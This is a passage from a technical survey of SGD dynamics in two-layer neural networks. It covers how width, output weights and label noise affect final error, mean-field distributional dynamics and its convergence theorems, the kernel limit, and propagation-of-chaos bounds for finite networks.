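In a committee network all output weights are 1, so $S=K$ and the final error rises with width. The formula then matches the one Goldt and colleagues derived for linear committee networks and confirmed with SGD runs. If each output weight is $1/K$, then $S=1/K$ and the final error is $\eta\sigma^2/(4K-2\eta)$, which falls with width.

Goldt and colleagues also simulated this second case, calling it a normalised committee network, with teacher output weights of $1/M$. For a four-neuron linear teacher, with $d=100$ and $\eta=\sigma=0.01$, the error fell as $K$ grew, which they attributed to a reduced learning rate. At these settings the formula gives $\tfrac12E\approx2.1\times10^{-6}$ for an eight-neuron committee and $3.1\times10^{-8}$ for its normalised counterpart, about 67 times less. The two networks can represent the same functions and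 differ only in a constant that multiplies each neuron's output.

The supplement to the same paper contains a related argument for linear networks with both layers trained. Multiplying all output weights by a constant $a$ and dividing all incoming weights by $a$ leaves the network's output unchanged but makes the first layer's part of each step $a^2$ times as large.

### The $1/K$ law without averaging

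A linearised version of the same calculation works for the denoising solution, again as an addition to what Goldt and colleagues published. Take one teacher neuron with weights $w^{\ast}$ of unit length, in the sense that $T_{11}=1$. All $K$ student neurons are close to it, and their output weights add up to $v^{\ast}$. Define the combined weight error $u=\sum_kv_k(w_k-w^{\ast})$. Because every copy has nearly the same input $\rho$ as the teacher neuron, the student's error on an example is $\delta\approx g'(\rho)\,u\cdot x/\sqrt d$, and summing the updates as before gives

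$$u\leftarrow u-\frac{\eta S}{\sqrt d}\,g'(\rho)\,\Delta\,x .$$

Noise spreads $u$ over all $d$ directions. Only one of these is the teacher's, so $u\cdot x$ is practically independent of $\rho$. Let $a$ now stand for the average of $g'(\rho)^2$, which is $2/(\pi\sqrt3)$, and let $q=|u|^2/d$. Leaving out the small $\eta^2\delta^2$ part,

$$\frac{dq}{dt}\approx-2\eta S\,a\,q+\eta^2S^2a\,\sigma^2 ,$$

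which settles at $q=\eta S\sigma^2/2$. Half the test error is $aq/2$, so

$$\tfrac12E\approx\frac{\eta S\sigma^2}{2\sqrt3\,\pi}.$$

With equal output weights $v_k=v^{\ast}/K$, the sum of squares is $S=(v^{\ast})^2/K$, and the formula reduces exactly to the $1/K$ law. The derivation does not require the copies' errors to be independent.

Each of the $K$ copies has an output weight $K$ times smaller than a lone neuron's, so each noisy label moves it $K$ times less and the variance added per step is $K^2$ times smaller. The pull back to the teacher neuron is only $K$ times weaker, because all $K$ copies help correct a shared error. Each copy therefore ends up with $1/K$ of a lone neuron's variance, and averaging the copies does not reduce it further.

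Keeping the omitted term changes the denominator to $2\sqrt3\,\pi-6\eta S/\sqrt5$. At $S=1$ this agrees with the single-neuron result that Goldt and colleagues reproduce from Biehl and Schwarze. The correction is noticeable when $v^{\ast}$ is large. With $v^{\ast}=4$ and $\eta=0.05$, a single neuron has $\eta S=0.8$, and the simpler formula underestimates the error by about a fifth.

For several teacher neurons and small learning rates, the simpler formula still holds if $S$ is computed over the whole student. In the experiment with $M=2$ and $v^{\ast}=4$, a two-neuron student has $S=4^2+4^2=32$. The five-neuron student, with equal output weights within each group, has $S=4^2/2+4^2/3\approx13.3$, so its final error should be about 2.4 times lower than the two-neuron student's.

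Each neuron in a committee network adds error by the same rule, and an output weight $v_k$ multiplies that neuron's share by $v_k^2$. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) derives a more general form, in which the expected loss near a minimum is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, times the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions). For a first layer at the perfect student, the trace is $\sum_kv_k^2\langle g'(\lambda_k)^2\rangle$.

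That derivation assumes that the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian. Label noise meets this condition up to a constant factor. According to *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021), its covariance at a solution that fits every example is the noise variance times the Hessian. This also explains why the copies stay together. Moving two copies apart in opposite directions leaves the output unchanged to first order, so the loss has no curvature in that direction and label noise doesn't push the neurons along it.

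### What width gains and what it costs

The error depends on $S$, so how the copies share the output matters more than how many there are. For a fixed total $v^{\ast}$, the sum of squares $S$ is smallest when all output weights are equal. If one copy has output weight $v^{\ast}$ and the other $K-1$ have weight zero, $S$ is $(v^{\ast})^2$, the same as for a single neuron, and the extra neurons do not affect the final error.

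The smaller steps also make learning slower. Near the solution, the pull towards the teacher is proportional to $\eta S$, so a student with $K$ equal copies needs $K$ times as many examples to settle as a student with one. Goldt and colleagues plot their learning curves against the number of steps divided by both $d$ and $K$, so the slowdown is easy to miss. At the same point on that axis, a six-neuron student has seen six times as many examples as a one-neuron student.

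A single neuron trained at learning rate $\eta/K$ has the same effective step size as $K$ equal copies trained at $\eta$, and in this model it reaches the same final error in the same time. The match is exact for linear networks with fixed output weights. Two such students compute the same function after every step if they start with the same $u$, have the same $\eta S$ and train on the same examples. It also follows that $K$ copies can be trained at a learning rate $K$ times larger than a single neuron can before training diverges. The wider student's advantage therefore comes from holding $\eta$ fixed as the width grows, which is why theories of very large networks scale width and learning rate together.

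If small output weights are what lowers the error, it should fall even when SGD does not train them. Richert and colleagues tested this with error-function students whose output weights were fixed at $\sqrt M/K$, learning from a teacher with output weights $1/\sqrt M$. With $M=2$, a noise variance of 0.01 and $\eta=1$, they compared students with $K=2$, 4 and 6 neurons and found that the final error fell roughly as $1/K$. The plateau before specialisation grew longer in proportion to $K$, but its height did not change. When they rescaled the learning rate to compensate for the width, the learning curves coincided.

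The wide student has a further disadvantage that a larger learning rate cannot remove. In the noise-free simulations of Richert and colleagues, the error of wider students at first fell exponentially, as it does for a student of the teacher's size, but later fell only as $1/t^2$. It slowed because two copies can differ while their sum stays almost right. Suppose their inputs are $\rho+\epsilon$ and $\rho-\epsilon$. The sum of their outputs is then wrong by about $g''(\rho)\,\epsilon^2$, so the test error is of order $\epsilon^4$ and the gradient that reduces $\epsilon$ is of order $\epsilon^3$. At that rate, $\epsilon$ decays as $1/\sqrt t$, so the error decays as $1/t^2$. Richert and colleagues call these slowly decaying differences soft modes.

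ReLU students behave similarly. In *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, Xu and Du (2023) studied a single ReLU teacher neuron with noise-free labels and output weights fixed at 1, training on the average gradient over all inputs instead of single examples. With one student neuron, the error falls exponentially, but they proved that with two or more it falls only as $1/t^3$. The exponent differs because ReLU has a kink. Two copies that differ by $\epsilon$ give the wrong sum only for inputs within about $\epsilon$ of the kink. The error is therefore of order $\epsilon^3$ and the gradient that shrinks $\epsilon$ is of order $\epsilon^2$, so $\epsilon$ decays as $1/t$.

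With noisy labels the final error is not zero, so these slowly shrinking differences matter only until they fall below the noise. Before that, they give the wide student a higher error than a narrow one with the same effective step size.

### Linear and ReLU networks: the error stays flat

For linear and ReLU students with both layers trained, Goldt and colleagues found that the final error stays the same as $K$ grows. Extra neurons therefore don't help, though the result is still better than in a committee network. (A line in the paper's list of contributions contradicts this finding, apparently by mistake.) They note that Lampinen and Ganguli had seen the same in linear networks trained by batch gradient descent from small initial weights.

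Goldt and colleagues suggest that the error stays flat because these students don't specialise, and so can't form the denoising solution. Lack of specialisation cannot be the full explanation, because linear networks never specialise, yet the error of a linear normalised committee falls with width. The effective step size is a better explanation, if we can work out which output weights SGD produces.

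Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that when linear and ReLU networks are trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the squared length of each neuron's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays constant. With the learning rates used here for the two layers, the constant quantity is $Q_{kk}-v_k^2$, so if all weights start small, $v_k^2\approx Q_{kk}$ throughout training. The proof relies on doubling a linear or ReLU neuron's incoming weights also doubling its output, which is not true of an error-function neuron.

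Suppose several ReLU neurons copy a teacher neuron whose incoming weights $w^{\ast}$ have unit length and whose output weight is $v^{\ast}$. By the balance rule, copy $k$ has incoming weights $v_kw^{\ast}$, so it supplies $v_k^2$ of the required output. These contributions must add up to $v^{\ast}$, so $S=v^{\ast}$ for any number of copies. An error-function neuron cannot rescale one layer to compensate for the other, because its incoming weights must match the length of $w^{\ast}$ to reproduce the shape of the teacher neuron's response. Its output weight must therefore shrink as more copies share the output. The ReLU argument is only a sketch, because the trained ReLU committees did not divide into clean groups of copies, and ReLU students with both layers trained may not either.

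In the linear case, we don't need to assume that the student's neurons copy the teacher's. Du and colleagues showed that $Q_{ik}-v_iv_k$ is constant for every pair of neurons in a linear network. If the weights start small, this constant is near zero, so $Q_{ik}\approx v_iv_k$, and the squared length of $u$ divided by $d$ is $\sum_{i,k}v_iv_kQ_{ik}\approx S^2$. Since $u$ has to match $u^{\ast}$, the teacher alone determines $S$. For four orthogonal teacher neurons of unit length with output weight 1, $S\approx2$ at every student width. Using this value in the linear formula, with $\eta=\sigma=0.01$, gives the middle row below. The label noise on the second layer hardly changes the result when $d$ is large.

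| Linear student, values of $\tfrac12E$ | $S$ | $K=4$ | $K=8$ | $K=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, output weights 1 | $K$ | $1.0\times10^{-6}$ | $2.1\times10^{-6}$ | $4.3\times10^{-6}$ |
| Both layers trained from small weights | about 2 | $5.1\times10^{-7}$ | $5.1\times10^{-7}$ | $5.1\times10^{-7}$ |
| Normalised committee, output weights $1/K$ | $1/K$ | $6.3\times10^{-8}$ | $3.1\times10^{-8}$ | $1.6\times10^{-8}$ |

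The order of the three rows matches the order in Goldt and colleagues' simulations.

### Better solutions that SGD does not reach

Goldt and colleagues were surprised that the normalised committee did better than a student free to train both layers. They checked that the normalised committee's final weights are also a fixed point of SGD on both layers, so a student that started there would stay. But SGD never reached that fixed point from small random weights.

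The balance rule explains this. A linear student can represent its teacher with many ways of dividing weight size between its layers, and training from small weights leads to a balanced division. In their supplement, Goldt and colleagues suggest that more balanced layers should give lower errors. But when there are many more inputs than neurons, the second layer's part of a step acts in at most $K$ of the $d$ directions, so nearly all the noise depends on $S$. Shrinking the output weights then helps even if it unbalances the network. In an eight-neuron normalised committee with a four-neuron teacher, for example, the squared output weights add up to 0.125, while the squared lengths $Q_{kk}$ of the incoming weights add up to at least 2.

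Label noise eventually disturbs the balance. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, proved that noisy labels shift weight size from one layer to the other over a number of steps that grows as $1/(\eta^2\sigma^2)$. In the very wide networks they studied, trained on a fixed data set, the incoming weights shrink. With far more inputs than neurons, the corresponding $\eta^2$ term in the overlap equations instead lengthens the incoming weights, so the output weights must shrink to keep the product the same. This lowers $S$ and therefore the error. For $\eta=\sigma=0.01$ and $d=100$, however, it would take on the order of $10^{10}$ examples to make a real difference.

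Goldt and colleagues report that wide error-function students may also stay on a long plateau before they reach the best denoising solution, with their neurons divided unevenly between the teacher neurons. They explain that an even division has only a slightly lower error, so little drives the student towards it. According to the formula for $S$, if six student neurons share two teacher neurons, dividing them four and two raises the final error by about 12 percent over an even split, and dividing them five and one raises it by 80 percent. Even the five-and-one student ends with an error 40 percent below that of a student with two neurons.

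## The infinite-width limit: a distribution of neurons that evolves in time

Mean-field theory divides the network's output by $K$ and multiplies the learning rate by $K$, so that width does not change how far a neuron moves per step. As $K$ grows, the neurons approach a smooth distribution, and a single differential equation describes how SGD changes it over time.

Several groups arrived at this equation in 2018. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, derived it from the SGD step and bounded the error of the approximation. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, treated the neurons as interacting particles and used formal arguments instead of full proofs. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos studied the same limit in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On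 the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, used it in proving a theorem about where training ends.

### From a list of neurons to a distribution

Collect the weights of neuron $k$ in one vector, $\theta_k=(v_k,\,w_k/\sqrt d)$, and write its response as $\varphi(x;\theta_k)=v_k\,g(\lambda_k)$. The output is then an average over neurons:

$$f(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\varphi(x;\theta_k)=\int\varphi(x;\theta)\,\rho(d\theta).$$

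The integral replaces the list of neurons with their empirical distribution $\rho$, which puts a weight of $1/K$ at each $\theta_k$. (In this section $\rho$ is a distribution over neurons, not a teacher neuron's weighted input.) Renumbering the neurons changes the list but not $\rho$. The integral is also defined when $\rho$ is a smooth density, which no finite network can match exactly.

Expanding the square in the test error gives a constant, a term linear in $\rho$ and a quadratic term:

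$$E(\rho)=\langle f^{\ast}(x)^2\rangle+2\int V(\theta)\,\rho(d\theta)+\iint U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta)\,\rho(d\theta'),$$

$$V(\theta)=-\langle f^{\ast}(x)\,\varphi(x;\theta)\rangle,\qquad U(\theta,\theta')=\langle\varphi(x;\theta)\,\varphi(x;\theta')\rangle .$$

The linear term lowers the error when neurons' responses correlate with the target. The quadratic term raises it when pairs of neurons respond alike, which keeps them from all learning the same feature. For the error-function activation, $V$ and $U$ are the arcsine terms in the overlap formula for $E$. Label noise doesn't change either function, because it averages out.

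### The equation of motion

With the factors of $K$ cancelled, one SGD step is

$$\theta_k\leftarrow\theta_k-\varepsilon\,\Delta\,\nabla_\theta\varphi(x;\theta_k),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the step size. Averaging over examples turns this into a step of $-\varepsilon\nabla\Psi(\theta_k;\rho)$, with

$$\Psi(\theta;\rho)=V(\theta)+\int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta')=\big\langle (f(x)-f^{\ast}(x))\,\varphi(x;\theta)\big\rangle .$$

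This function is the potential that acts on a single neuron. It equals the correlation between the neuron's response and the network's current error. Every neuron moves downhill on the same potential, and the other neurons affect its motion only through $\rho$.

Let $t$ be $\varepsilon$ times the number of steps, and let $\varepsilon$ go to zero. The random differences between examples then average out, and each neuron follows $d\theta/dt=-\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)$. Since neurons move but never appear or vanish, their density changes only by flowing from place to place:

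$$\partial_t\rho_t=\nabla\cdot\big(\rho_t\,\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\big).$$

Mei and colleagues call this equation the distributional dynamics. They proved that if the initial neurons are independent draws from $\rho_0$, the empirical distribution of the trained neurons converges to $\rho_t$ at any fixed time as $K\to\infty$ and $\varepsilon\to0$. Probability theorists call this property propagation of chaos. The proof requires bounded labels and a bounded response $\varphi$ with well-behaved gradients.

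Along a solution, the test error never rises:

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=-2\int|\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)|^2\,\rho_t(d\theta).$$

One can also read the equation as gradient descent on $E(\rho)$ itself, if one chooses the right way to measure distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance $W_2(\rho,\rho')$ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that neurons must travel to turn $\rho$ into $\rho'$. Over a short time $\tau$, the dynamics approximately picks the distribution that minimises

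$$E(\rho)+\frac{1}{\tau}\,W_2(\rho,\rho_t)^2 .$$

A small step of ordinary gradient descent makes the same kind of trade-off, between lowering the loss and keeping the weights close to where they were.

### Convex in the distribution but not in the weights

The output is linear in $\rho$, and the squared error is a convex function of the output. Mixing two distributions in proportions $1-a$ and $a$ therefore gives

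$$E\big((1-a)\rho_0+a\rho_1\big)=(1-a)E(\rho_0)+aE(\rho_1)-a(1-a)\big\langle(f_0-f_1)^2\big\rangle,$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the two networks' outputs. The mixture never does worse than the average of its parts, so $E$ has no local minimum in $\rho$ that isn't also a global one.

The same isn't true of the weights. Take a teacher with one error-function neuron of unit length and output weight 1. A student whose neurons all equal the teacher neuron has zero error. Reversing the sign of every weight in that student gives a second student with zero error, because the error function is odd. Averaging the two students' weights gives a network whose weights are all zero, with $E=1/3$, whereas averaging their distributions gives a network with half its neurons from each student, which still has zero error.

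SGD can't use this convexity directly. Mixing two distributions would require some neurons to jump from one place to another, but SGD moves them continuously. While the neurons occupy two separate regions, the fraction in each stays fixed. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026) describe the same obstacle geometrically in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*. The error is convex along mixtures but usually not along the paths neurons travel, so the standard convergence proofs for convex problems don't apply.

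The flow can therefore stop at a bad distribution. It is stationary whenever $\nabla\Psi=0$ at every neuron, but at a global minimum every neuron must be at the lowest point of $\Psi$ over the whole space. For example, neurons that all start with identical weights can never separate to match a teacher with two different neurons. This is an extreme form of the committee plateau, with infinitely many neurons. The neurons have to start spread out to avoid it.

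### A worked example: telling two Gaussians apart

Mei and colleagues tested the equation on a classification problem that a single neuron can't solve. Inputs labelled $+1$ are Gaussian with standard deviation $1+s$ in every direction, and those labelled $-1$ are Gaussian with standard deviation $1-s$. Both classes have mean zero, so only the length of the input distinguishes them. The network's output weights are fixed at 1, and its activation function is flat, then rises linearly, then is flat again. The error is the average squared difference from the labels, so a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

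Rotating the inputs doesn't change this problem. If the initial distribution of weight vectors is the same in every direction, it stays that way, and only the distribution of lengths $r=|w|/\sqrt d$ changes. The equation in $d$ dimensions then reduces to one in a single variable, which is easy to solve numerically. No finite set of neurons has this symmetry, so this simplification works only in the limit.

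With $d=40$, $K=800$, $s=0.8$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, histograms of the lengths of the 800 trained weight vectors closely matched the numerical solution at several times during training. Single SGD runs also ended with errors close to the smallest that any rotationally symmetric distribution can reach. For small enough $s$ (up to about 0.47 in high dimension), the best distribution spreads the neurons evenly over a sphere of a particular radius.

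They also proved that SGD converges on this problem if the input dimension $d$ is large enough and the starting distribution of lengths has a bounded density and an error below 1. If $K$ is also at least a constant times $d$, SGD comes within any chosen margin of the best possible error with high probability. The number of examples it needs is proportional to $d$ and doesn't depend on $K$.

A second experiment used ReLU neurons with trained output weights and offsets, on inputs whose classes differed in only 60 of 320 directions. The error of 800-neuron networks had long plateaus, which the limiting equation reproduced, so plateaus are not limited to small networks.

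Width does not guarantee a low error either. When Mei and colleagues replaced the activation function with one that first falls and then rises, SGD reached a low error from one initial scale of the weights and a high error from another. The limiting equation predicted both outcomes, so adding neurons to the network with the high error would only make it follow that prediction more closely.

### When the flow reaches the global minimum

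Adding noise to the weights is one way to escape bad stationary points. Mei and colleagues studied a version of SGD that adds a small Gaussian perturbation to every weight at each step and also applies weight decay. The perturbations add a diffusion term to the equation, which spreads the neurons over the whole space. They proved that the flow then converges to its only stationary distribution. If the perturbations are small enough, this distribution nearly minimises the regularised error. The theorem requires smooth, bounded potentials and an initial distribution with a density. The convergence time doesn't depend on $K$, but judging by the proof, it can grow exponentially with the number of weights per neuron.

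Without added noise, they had no general convergence theorem. Chizat and Bach found one that relies on how a neuron's response scales with its weights. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU neuron by $c>0$ multiplies its response by $c^2$. Write $\theta=ru$, with length $r$ and direction $u$. The potential is then $r^2\Psi(u;\rho)$, and the length changes as

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-2r\,\Psi(u;\rho_t).$$

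A neuron therefore grows exponentially while its direction has a negative potential. At a global minimum, no direction has a negative potential. If the flow converged to any other distribution, some region of directions would have a negative potential, and we can choose this region so that neurons at its border move inwards. If the initial neurons cover every direction, they continue to do so, because the flow deforms their distribution continuously. Some neurons would then lie in the region and grow without bound, which contradicts the assumed convergence.

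The theorem that follows from this argument has two main conditions:

- For activation functions that scale like ReLU, the initial neurons must surround the origin, so that every path from a small sphere to a large one meets them.
- For bounded, S-shaped activation functions, only the output weight scales in this way. It is enough to start with all output weights at zero and incoming weights that cover every possible vector.

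The theorem also requires a technical regularity condition. Under these conditions, if the flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. ReLU's kink makes the gradient discontinuous, so Chizat and Bach applied the theorem to a smoother parameterisation of the same networks. The theorem doesn't show whether the flow converges, how long it takes or how many neurons it needs. According to *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025), global convergence can't be guaranteed for quadratic energies in general, so the network's special structure is essential.

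*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends the theorem to smooth relatives of ReLU such as GELU and SiLU, to networks with several outputs, and to Gaussian initial weights. Like Chizat and Bach, Petit et al. have to assume that the flow converges.

The condition on the initial spread can fail in high dimension even with ordinary random weights. Chen and Ge (2024), in *Mean-Field Analysis for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with Gaussian Input*, studied targets that depend on only a few directions of the input. Take $f^{\ast}=x_1+x_1x_2x_3$. If a neuron has no weight on $x_2$ or $x_3$, its gradient gives it none, because the relevant averages cancel. When $d$ is large, random weights put only a vanishing share of their length on any fixed direction, so nearly all neurons start with almost no weight on $x_2$ or $x_3$. Chen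 and Ge's bound implies that the test error, which starts at 2, can't fall much below 1 over any fixed training time, even with infinitely many neurons. Adding a term $x_1x_2$ to the target removes this problem, because neurons that have learned $x_1$ then receive a gradient towards $x_2$, and afterwards towards $x_3$. Under a slightly stronger condition, Chen and Ge proved that the error decays exponentially. Their proof uses an initial distribution and learning rates chosen for this purpose, and averages several independently trained networks.

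### How fast it converges

Chizat and colleagues proved a convergence rate for infinitely wide ReLU networks whose teacher is itself a smooth density of neurons. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, their bound is

$$E(\rho_t)\le E(\rho_0)\,(1+t/C)^{-\left(1+\frac{2\gamma+2}{d}\right)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the number of derivatives that the initial density has, and must be at least $d/2$. The exponent is therefore always above 2. The theorem is local, so the student must start close to the teacher, and both densities must be positive in every direction. It also covers only even functions and output weights of one sign.

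The decay follows a power law because fine ripples in the density hardly affect the network's output, so the gradient removes them slowly. In a simplified periodic model that corresponds to $d=2$, a ripple ten times finer takes a hundred times as long to fade. Smooth densities contain fewer fine ripples, so they converge faster.

In experiments with $d=2$ and 800 neurons in both student and teacher, every run converged, including those that started too far away for the theorem to apply. The exponent matters for real networks. In *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, Glasgow and Bruna (2026) show that, under regularity conditions, if the limit's error falls faster than $1/t^2$, a finite network can reach the same accuracy with a number of neurons that is only polynomial in the dimension and the inverse of the error.

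### The kernel limit

A different infinite-width limit appears if one divides the output by $\sqrt K$ and does not multiply the learning rate by $K$. The difference is easiest to see from how the output changes in the mean-field limit. Combining the equations above gives

$$\partial_tf_t(x)=-\big\langle H_t(x,x')\,(f_t(x')-f^{\ast}(x'))\big\rangle_{x'},\qquad H_t(x,x')=\int\nabla_\theta\varphi(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\varphi(x';\theta)\,\rho_t(d\theta).$$

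Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden derived an equation of this form. The kernel $H_t$ determines how much correcting the error at one input changes the output at another. In the mean-field limit the neurons move a finite distance, so the kernel changes during training and can adapt to the target.

With the $\sqrt K$ scaling, each neuron's gradient contains a factor $1/\sqrt K$, so the neuron moves only about $1/\sqrt K$ as far, or one hundredth as far at $K=10{,}000$. The output still changes by a finite amount because it sums the effects of $K$ small movements, each multiplied by $1/\sqrt K$. As $K$ tends to infinity, the weights barely move, so $H_t$ keeps its initial value and training amounts to fitting a linear model with fixed random features. As Petit and colleagues point out, whether a wide network learns features therefore depends on its scaling as well as its architecture.

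The two regimes can occur in the same training run. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) showed that, for a suitable initial scale of the weights, the network first behaves like a kernel method. On longer time scales, the neurons move far enough for the mean-field description to apply instead.

The difference affects test error. *Gradient descent on infinitely wide neural networks* (Bach and Chizat, 2022) compared training both layers of a ReLU network with 1,000 neurons against training only its output weights, which is another kernel method. Only two input coordinates determined the class. Training both layers gave lower test errors across different numbers of examples and input dimensions. In the wide limit, training only the output weights selects the classifier with the smallest kernel norm. That norm is infinite unless the function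 has at least $d/2$ derivatives, which excludes even a single ReLU neuron. Training both layers minimises a different norm, which is finite for a single neuron, so the network can concentrate on a few useful directions.

### What redundancy means in the limit

In the mean-field description, neurons are interchangeable samples from $\rho_t$. Removing half of them at random and averaging over the rest leaves the output nearly the same, provided that enough remain to represent the distribution. This holds even when the neurons are not copies of each other. In the problem with two Gaussians, the best distribution covers a whole sphere, so no two neurons are alike, but any one of them can be removed with little effect.

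The denoising solution is the special case in which $\rho$ has $M$ peaks, one for each teacher neuron. If a fraction $p_m$ of the student's neurons sits at peak $m$, each needs an output weight of $v^{\ast}_m/p_m$. The student then equals the teacher for any positive fractions. The preference for an even division comes from the noise of finite SGD steps and disappears in the limit.

### Does the limit show that wider is better?

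The distributional dynamics doesn't contain the width $K$, so it predicts that test error stops depending on width once the network is wide enough. That infinitely wide networks learn well therefore doesn't imply that wider networks learn better. Mei and colleagues present the dynamics as an explanation of why adding neurons does no harm. Width can still help as the network approaches the limit, for two reasons.

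First, a small network may be unable to represent the target. If the best distribution is a smooth density, more neurons approximate it better. With a teacher of $M$ neurons, however, this advantage ends at $K=M$.

The second reason is that a small network can get stuck where a larger one doesn't. With a teacher of four ReLU neurons, Chizat and Bach found that students with 10 and 100 neurons reached the global minimum, but a student with 5 did not. Bach and Chizat repeated the test with 100 inputs and ten teacher neurons, using noise-free labels and fresh batches of 100 examples for 10,000 steps. They trained 30 students at each width and counted a run as successful if its error ended below $10^{-3}$. The success rate rose quickly towards 1 as the width increased beyond $M$. Here width lowers the average test error by making training more reliable, so there is little left to gain once nearly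 every run succeeds. The theorems don't explain why such moderate widths are enough.

The limit doesn't explain the fall in error that Goldt and colleagues found with noisy labels. Dividing the output by $K$ makes the output weights $v_k/K$, and the first-layer learning rate in the plain-sum notation becomes $\eta=Kd\varepsilon$. The effective step size is then

$$\eta\sum_{k=1}^K\Big(\frac{v_k}{K}\Big)^2=d\varepsilon\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^Kv_k^2 .$$

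This is $d\varepsilon$ times the average squared output weight. Adding neurons of the same kind doesn't change that average, so the final error of copied neurons is the same at every width. In the limit, $d\varepsilon$ goes to zero and the error due to label noise vanishes. The $1/K$ law of the denoising solution comes from a different way of widening the network, although the solution may look like a mean-field distribution.

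A global minimum guarantees a low test error only if $E$ is the test error. It is in one-pass SGD, although Bach and Chizat note that a very wide network may then underfit if it is trained on too few examples. Mei and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that the same equations apply if one replaces the population with a fixed set of $n$ examples. $E$ is then the training error, the individual noisy labels enter $V$, and the global minimum may fit their noise.

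## How far a finite network strays from the infinite-width limit

The distributional dynamics does not depend on width, so it describes a real network only if the network's $K$ neurons stay close to it. At the start of training, the gap is a sampling error that shrinks as $1/K$. It is harder to determine how training changes that error, and harder still to determine whether a smaller gap means a lower test error.

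### The gap before training

Draw $K$ neurons independently from $\rho$. At any input, the network's output $f_K(x)$ is an average of $K$ independent responses whose mean is the limit's output $f_\infty(x)$. The expected squared gap between the two outputs, averaged over inputs, is therefore

$$\frac1K\Big(\int\big\langle\varphi(x;\theta)^2\big\rangle\,\rho(d\theta)-\big\langle f_\infty(x)^2\big\rangle\Big).$$

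If a network has $K$ error-function neurons with incoming weights of unit length and output weights of $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the infinite-width limit outputs zero. Each neuron's squared response averages $1/3$, so the mean squared gap between the network and the limit is $1/(3K)$. With 100 neurons the typical gap is 0.058, and halving it takes 400 neurons. The gap does not depend on the input dimension.

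In their 2019 paper, Mei and colleagues compare this with Barron's 1993 theorem, which bounds the error of the best network with $K$ neurons. For a sufficiently smooth target, that error is also at most a constant times $1/K$, where the constant depends on the target's smoothness and the size of the inputs. But SGD may not find the best network.

### Why the standard bound grows exponentially

After one training step the neurons are no longer independent, because each neuron's update depends on the network's error, which depends on all of them. The usual proof therefore introduces $K$ imaginary reference neurons, which start with the same weights as the real ones but follow the limit's potential $\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)$ instead of the network's own. The reference neurons don't influence one another, so at every time $t$ they are still independent draws from $\rho_t$, and their average output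 still has a squared gap of order $1/K$. The remaining step is to show that the real neurons stay near their reference neurons.

Let $\delta$ be the typical distance between a real neuron and its partner, which starts at zero. Two effects increase it. The real potential comes from $K$ sampled neurons instead of the whole distribution, which changes the force on each neuron by about $1/\sqrt K$. Once the partners have separated, they also sit at different points of the potential and feel different slopes. If $L$ bounds how fast the slope can change, then

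$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}\le L\,\delta+\frac{C}{\sqrt K},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta(t)\le\frac{C}{L\sqrt K}\,\big(e^{Lt}-1\big).$$

The second inequality is Grönwall's. The squared gap in the output is then at most of order $e^{2Lt}/K$. Doubling the width adds only $0.35/L$ to the time for which this bound guarantees a given accuracy.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every neuron always separates from its partner at the greatest possible rate. In a valley of the potential, neighbouring neurons move closer together.

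### Removing the dimension

The 2018 version of the theory needed $K$ to be much larger than the number $p$ of weights per neuron. The 2019 paper removed this requirement for one-pass SGD with bounded activation functions. If the output weights are fixed, then with probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$ the finite network's test error differs from the limit's, at every step up to time $T$, by at most

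$$Ce^{CT}\left[\frac{\sqrt{\log K}+z}{\sqrt K}+\big(\sqrt{p+\log K}+z\big)\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right].$$

The first term comes from the finite width and doesn't contain $p$. The second comes from the finite step size $\varepsilon$, which must be small compared with $1/p$. High-dimensional problems therefore still need more examples, but not more neurons. For example, when the task is to tell two Gaussians apart, the width needed for a near-optimal error no longer grows with $d$.

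The factor $e^{CT}$ remains. It becomes $e^{CT^3}$ when SGD also trains the output weights, because they can grow during training and amplify the neurons' movements. If one also adds Gaussian noise to the weights, Mei and colleagues' bound contains an exponential of an exponential and again depends on the dimension. This bound is useful only for times well below $\log\log K$, which is 2.6 for a million neurons.

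### Training for longer than log d

When the error bound contains a Grönwall factor, a number of neurons polynomial in $d$ keeps the bound small only for training times up to about $\log d$. Many high-dimensional problems take longer to train because the neurons first spend a long time near a plateau.

Added noise can help here, despite the bound above. It keeps spreading the neurons out, and under a condition called a log-Sobolev inequality, it makes their distribution approach equilibrium exponentially fast. Deviations then die out instead of accumulating, which gives bounds that hold for all times. But Glasgow and Bruna point out that the exponential factor often reappears in the training time. Learning features accurately typically requires reducing the noise gradually, and the known guarantees then require exponentially long training.

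A result without added noise came from Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*. Their neurons have equal output weights and incoming weights confined to a sphere, and they learn from a teacher with finitely many neurons. The theorem has two main conditions, besides some technical ones:

- Near each teacher neuron, the potential must be strongly convex, so that it pulls student neurons in.
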